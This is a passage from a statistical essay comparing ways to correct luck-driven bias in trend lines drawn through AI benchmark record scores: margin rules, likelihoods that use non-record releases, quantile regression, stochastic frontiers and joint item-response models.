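Both versions depend on a good estimate of the noise share. Published error bars often include noise common to all the models, so using them unchanged lowers the records too much. The correction also lowers the scores of real breakthroughs too much. With a noise share of 25% and a total standard deviation of two points, the noise has a standard deviation of one point. The correction would still subtract 2.5 points from the score of a model ten points above the trend, although luck of that size is rare.

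### Require a margin

Another approach is to count a record only if the new model beats the previous best by a clear margin. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed such a rule for machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and learn from each score. The leaderboard changes only if a new entry beats the best score so far by more than the margin.

This limits how much a team can gain by tuning its entries to the test. Suppose the test has n questions and a team makes k submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score is very likely to be within an error of order (log k/n)^(1/3) of the best true score so far, however the team uses the feedback. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order (log k/n)^(1/2).

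On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √(k/n). To show this, Blum and Hardt submitted random answers to yes-or-no questions, kept the sets that scored above half, and combined them by majority vote. The combined entry did well on the leaderboard's questions but was no better than guessing on others.

They also give a version that calculates the margin from the data. For each task, the analyst subtracts the old record holder's result from the new model's. The margin is one standard error of the average difference, which corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15. By Wang's rule of thumb, that is about 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The median rise in the top score during 2025 was 0.8 points, so more than half of that year's 13 records beat the previous record by less than this margin.

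When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, only a few places in the top ten changed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that, to keep the same accuracy, the number of test questions has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. Public AI benchmarks have a similar problem if many teams tune their systems separately and share what they learn.

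A margin reduces the number of false records, but the records that pass it can contain more luck. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, studied observations that exceed all earlier ones by at least δ. With Gumbel noise of scale b and an effective number of contenders K, the long-run share of contenders that pass is

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(δ/b)).

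Raising the bar by δ therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of rivals by e^(δ/b). By the same reasoning as for ordinary records, the average luck of a model that passes is b ln(1/p).

The table uses the earlier example, with 20 contenders and 14 points of progress a year and noise with a standard deviation of two points:

| Margin (points) | Share of contenders that pass | Records a year | Average luck (points) |
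|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 23% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.8 | 4.9 |

With a two-point margin, a line through the remaining records is 3.1 points too high instead of 1.6. Every new model in this example really is better than the previous ones, so the margin removes genuine improvements and keeps the luckiest scores.

The effect is milder under the Ladder rule because a new model only has to beat the last accepted record by the margin, so several small gains can add up to a new record. Under the same assumptions, the average luck of accepted records levels off at about 3.0 points for very wide margins. Blum and Hardt's guarantee applies to the score displayed at each date, which lags behind progress between records, and not to a line through the accepted records.

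If the noise has a limited range, no result after the first counts as a record under Gouet and colleagues' rule once the margin exceeds that range plus one step of progress. In random walks, Edery and colleagues found that a required margin only lowers the number of records by a constant factor, and the count still grows as the square root of the number of steps.

A margin is therefore useful for deciding whether a new model is really better than the old record holder, but it is a poor way to correct the level of a trend line unless the analyst also subtracts the extra luck.

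### Use the releases that set no record

A contender's failure to beat the record is evidence that the trend is not far above the record. An analyst can use this evidence even if the contender's exact score was never published, as long as its release date is known.

Let the trend be a + bt, and let the noise have density f and cumulative distribution F. A record with score x, released at time t, contributes f(x − a − bt) to the likelihood. A contender that fell short of the record r contributes F(r − a − bt), the probability of scoring no higher than r. The analyst chooses the a and b that maximize the product of these terms.

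In the earlier example of six equally good models, a line through the three records rose by 0.93 points per release. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the other three models' scores, but knows that they fell short of the record and that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A fit that uses this information gives a slope of 0.13, close to the true value of zero.

A shortcut based on Gumbel noise requires only the number of contenders and the standard deviation of their scores around the trend. Suppose the standard deviation is two points and comes entirely from noise, which gives a Gumbel scale of 1.56. A line fitted to the records rises 14 points a year and reaches 100 in the middle of the second year. Records were set by 8 of 20 contenders in the first year and 6 of 40 in the second.

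1. The expected excess in the first year is −1.56 × ln(8/20) = 1.4 points.
2. The expected excess in the second year is −1.56 × ln(6/40) = 3.0 points.
3. The corrected line therefore stands at 97.0 in the middle of the second year.
4. The excess grew by 1.5 points in a year, so the corrected slope is 12.5 points a year.

The original line reaches a score of 125 after 21 months, and the corrected line reaches it after 27. The correction is uncertain because chance affects the number of records. As a result, the slope correction of 1.5 points a year has a standard error of about 0.7 points a year.

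Both methods estimate the trend of the typical contender. If contenders differ in ability, an analyst who wants the best true score should remove only the part of the record's excess over the typical contender that comes from noise. The estimate also depends on which models are counted as contenders. Including models that had no chance of setting a record lowers the line, while leaving out serious attempts reintroduces some of the bias.

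### Fit a high quantile

Some analysts draw an *outer envelope*, a curve through the best points on a chart. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) keeps a model only if no other model achieved a higher score with a smaller input, such as less computing power, and then fits an S-shaped curve to those models. Noise pushes such an envelope outward because a lucky score can raise it, but an unlucky score can't lower it if another model already has a higher one. Each additional model adds another chance of a lucky score.

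A high quantile, such as the 90th percentile (the score that 90% of models don't exceed), is less sensitive than the top score to the number of models. If nothing improves and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of two points, the top score is on average 3.1 points too high after ten releases and 5.0 after 100, while the 90th percentile of the distribution stays 2.6 points above the true score however many models come out.

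*Quantile regression* fits a line to such a percentile. For the quantile τ, it minimizes the sum of the points' vertical distances from the line, weighted by τ for points above the line and by 1 − τ for points below. With τ at 0.9, a point above the line counts nine times as much as one equally far below, so the fitted line leaves about 10% of the points above it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, applied this method to about 5,000 existing open-weight models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. On six benchmarks, they fitted the 98th percentile of scores as an S-shaped function of the computing power used for a model's initial training. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

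The curve was intended to lie above 98% of later models' scores. The actual share differed from that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. On four of the six benchmarks, the error was within two points. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, more than 2% of later models scored above the curve because the best achievable score for a given amount of computing had risen.

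One of their examples shows why they did not fit the highest scores. A one-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. An envelope would pass through the 83% score, whatever the reason for it.

In a separate fit that included release dates, the 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. These figures describe the top few percent of models of that size rather than the single best one.

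Quantile regression does not remove the noise from the scores. If true scores have a standard deviation of two points around the trend and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the 98th percentile of measured scores is about 0.5 points above the 98th percentile of true scores. As long as both standard deviations stay constant, this bias raises the trend line without changing its slope, even if the number of releases grows.

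The method also needs a lot of data. Among 28 flagships, fewer than one should lie above the 98th percentile, so the fitted line would in effect trace the top few models. Adding hundreds of small models helps only if the analyst can adjust for their size or training compute, because many weak releases lower the percentile even when the best models keep improving. This information is often missing for frontier models. In Costa's dataset, 19 of 27 closed systems had no estimate of training compute, including every closed release from 2026.

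### Separate shortfall from noise

A *stochastic frontier* model describes each score as

score = frontier + noise − shortfall.

The noise can be positive or negative, but the shortfall is never negative. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced such models in 1977 to estimate how much companies could produce with given inputs. For AI models, the frontier would be the best true score attainable at each date, and the shortfall would be how far a particular model's true score falls below it.

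The analyst can distinguish symmetric noise from shortfalls by the shape of the scatter, because the noise spreads scores equally in both directions while shortfalls produce a long lower tail. *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors* (2026) uses an exponential distribution for the shortfalls, and *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) uses half of a normal distribution. A computer fits the frontier, the noise distribution and the shortfall distribution together.

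With exponential shortfalls, a rough version is possible by hand:

1. Fit an ordinary line to all releases and find each score's distance from it.
2. Average the cubes of these distances. The result should be −2m³, where m is the average shortfall.
3. Subtract m² from the variance of the distances to get the variance of the noise.
4. Raise the line by m to get the frontier.

For example, if the average cube is −54 and the variance is 13, then m is 3 and the noise has a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of two points. The frontier lies three points above the ordinary line. A lucky score at the top of the chart has much less influence on this frontier than on an envelope, because all the releases help determine where the frontier lies.

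This method is weak in small samples because lopsidedness is hard to measure in them. If the average shortfall were one point and the noise still had a standard deviation of two, the analyst would need about 750 releases to expect a skewness twice its standard error. In a smaller sample, the scatter may even be skewed the wrong way, and the estimated average shortfall is then zero. Near 100%, the noise itself has a longer lower tail, which can look like shortfall. No one seems to have published a fit of this kind to language model scores yet.

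### Estimate everything in one model

The most demanding remedy is to estimate the abilities, the noise and the trend together from the result of every model on every task. The usual starting point is item-response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who answered different questions. It works like the ECI's formula, but with a difficulty and a steepness for each task instead of each benchmark. A complete version adds a curve for how ability changes with release date, and scatter around that curve. If a model has few or inconsistent results, the fit moves its estimated ability further toward the trend, much as the shrinkage method does, but the analyst doesn't have to work out the model's noise share separately.

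A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of abilities. To estimate the best true score at each date, the analyst finds the highest ability up to that date in each set, then averages those maxima across the sets. Using the model with the highest average ability instead would give too low an estimate, because other models rank first in some of the sets.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, applies this approach to METR's task results. It models each task's difficulty as depending on the logarithm of the time humans take, with extra variation because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. It then tries four curves for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well, and tests of how well they would predict left-out results did not show which was best.

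Their forecasts differ widely. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month (apparently a calendar month, not the 167 working hours used above) and one of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals:

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
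| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the assumed range for that date. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. This is close to METR's own estimate at the time, so the more elaborate method changed the rate very little.

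A longer history helps to distinguish some curve shapes. Korenblit later added a bent line to the comparison, with a break in early 2024 and a slope more than seven times as steep afterwards. It received 64% of the weight among the candidate curves. This is evidence about past growth and doesn't show whether the newer rate will continue.

The result of a joint model also depends on its assumptions about noise. The forum post argued that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long because METR did not allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR described another Bayesian model that used the same definition of the 80% horizon but gave horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post overstated the variation in difficulty by treating researchers'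 guesses at human times as measurements. The post's author agreed that ignoring errors in the human times made all the intervals too narrow.

A statistical model that treats six runs on one task as independent evidence will underestimate the noise and shrink the scores too little. Nguyen and Fithian therefore allow the runs to be correlated, which gives less weight to repetitions. They estimate abilities without using release dates, so their fit does not pull the estimates toward any trend.

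Other joint models have given different rates of progress. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines several benchmarks with human completion times and finds that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. When METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* in March 2026, it had not explored such models thoroughly, but it thought they were relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their confidence intervals.

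A joint model removes selection on luck only if the analyst fits the trend to all the contenders. Ho and colleagues jointly estimated the abilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks, but drew their trend line through only the record holders, which reintroduced that selection. A joint model also can't correct for best-of-n results that developers reported as single runs, or for strong models that nobody tested.

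It also cannot detect an error that affects all the tasks in the same way. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons could be a shared measurement artefact. Settling this would take a different kind of test, such as measuring AI performance in real work, rather than a better statistical model fitted to the same kinds of tasks.

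### Which remedy to use

| Question | Data needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do leading companies' main models improve? | Scores of all models that meet a fixed rule | Choose models before seeing scores |
| How good were the record holders really? | Access to the models and fresh tasks | Test them again and fit only the new scores |
| What was the best true score at each date? | Scores and noise estimates for all contenders | Shrink by √(1 − noise share), then take the maximum |
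| Is the new leader better than the old one? | Both models' results on each task | Require a margin |
| What is the trend if only record scores are public? | Record scores and the dates of other contenders | Model the running maximum |
| What do the top few percent of models achieve? | Hundreds of comparable releases | Quantile regression |
| How far do models fall short of the frontier? | Hundreds of releases with clearly lopsided scatter | Stochastic frontier |
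| How fast is ability growing, and how uncertain is the rate? | Results of all contenders on each task | Joint model |
| When will a leaderboard first show 90%? | Record scores | None, because the luck counts |
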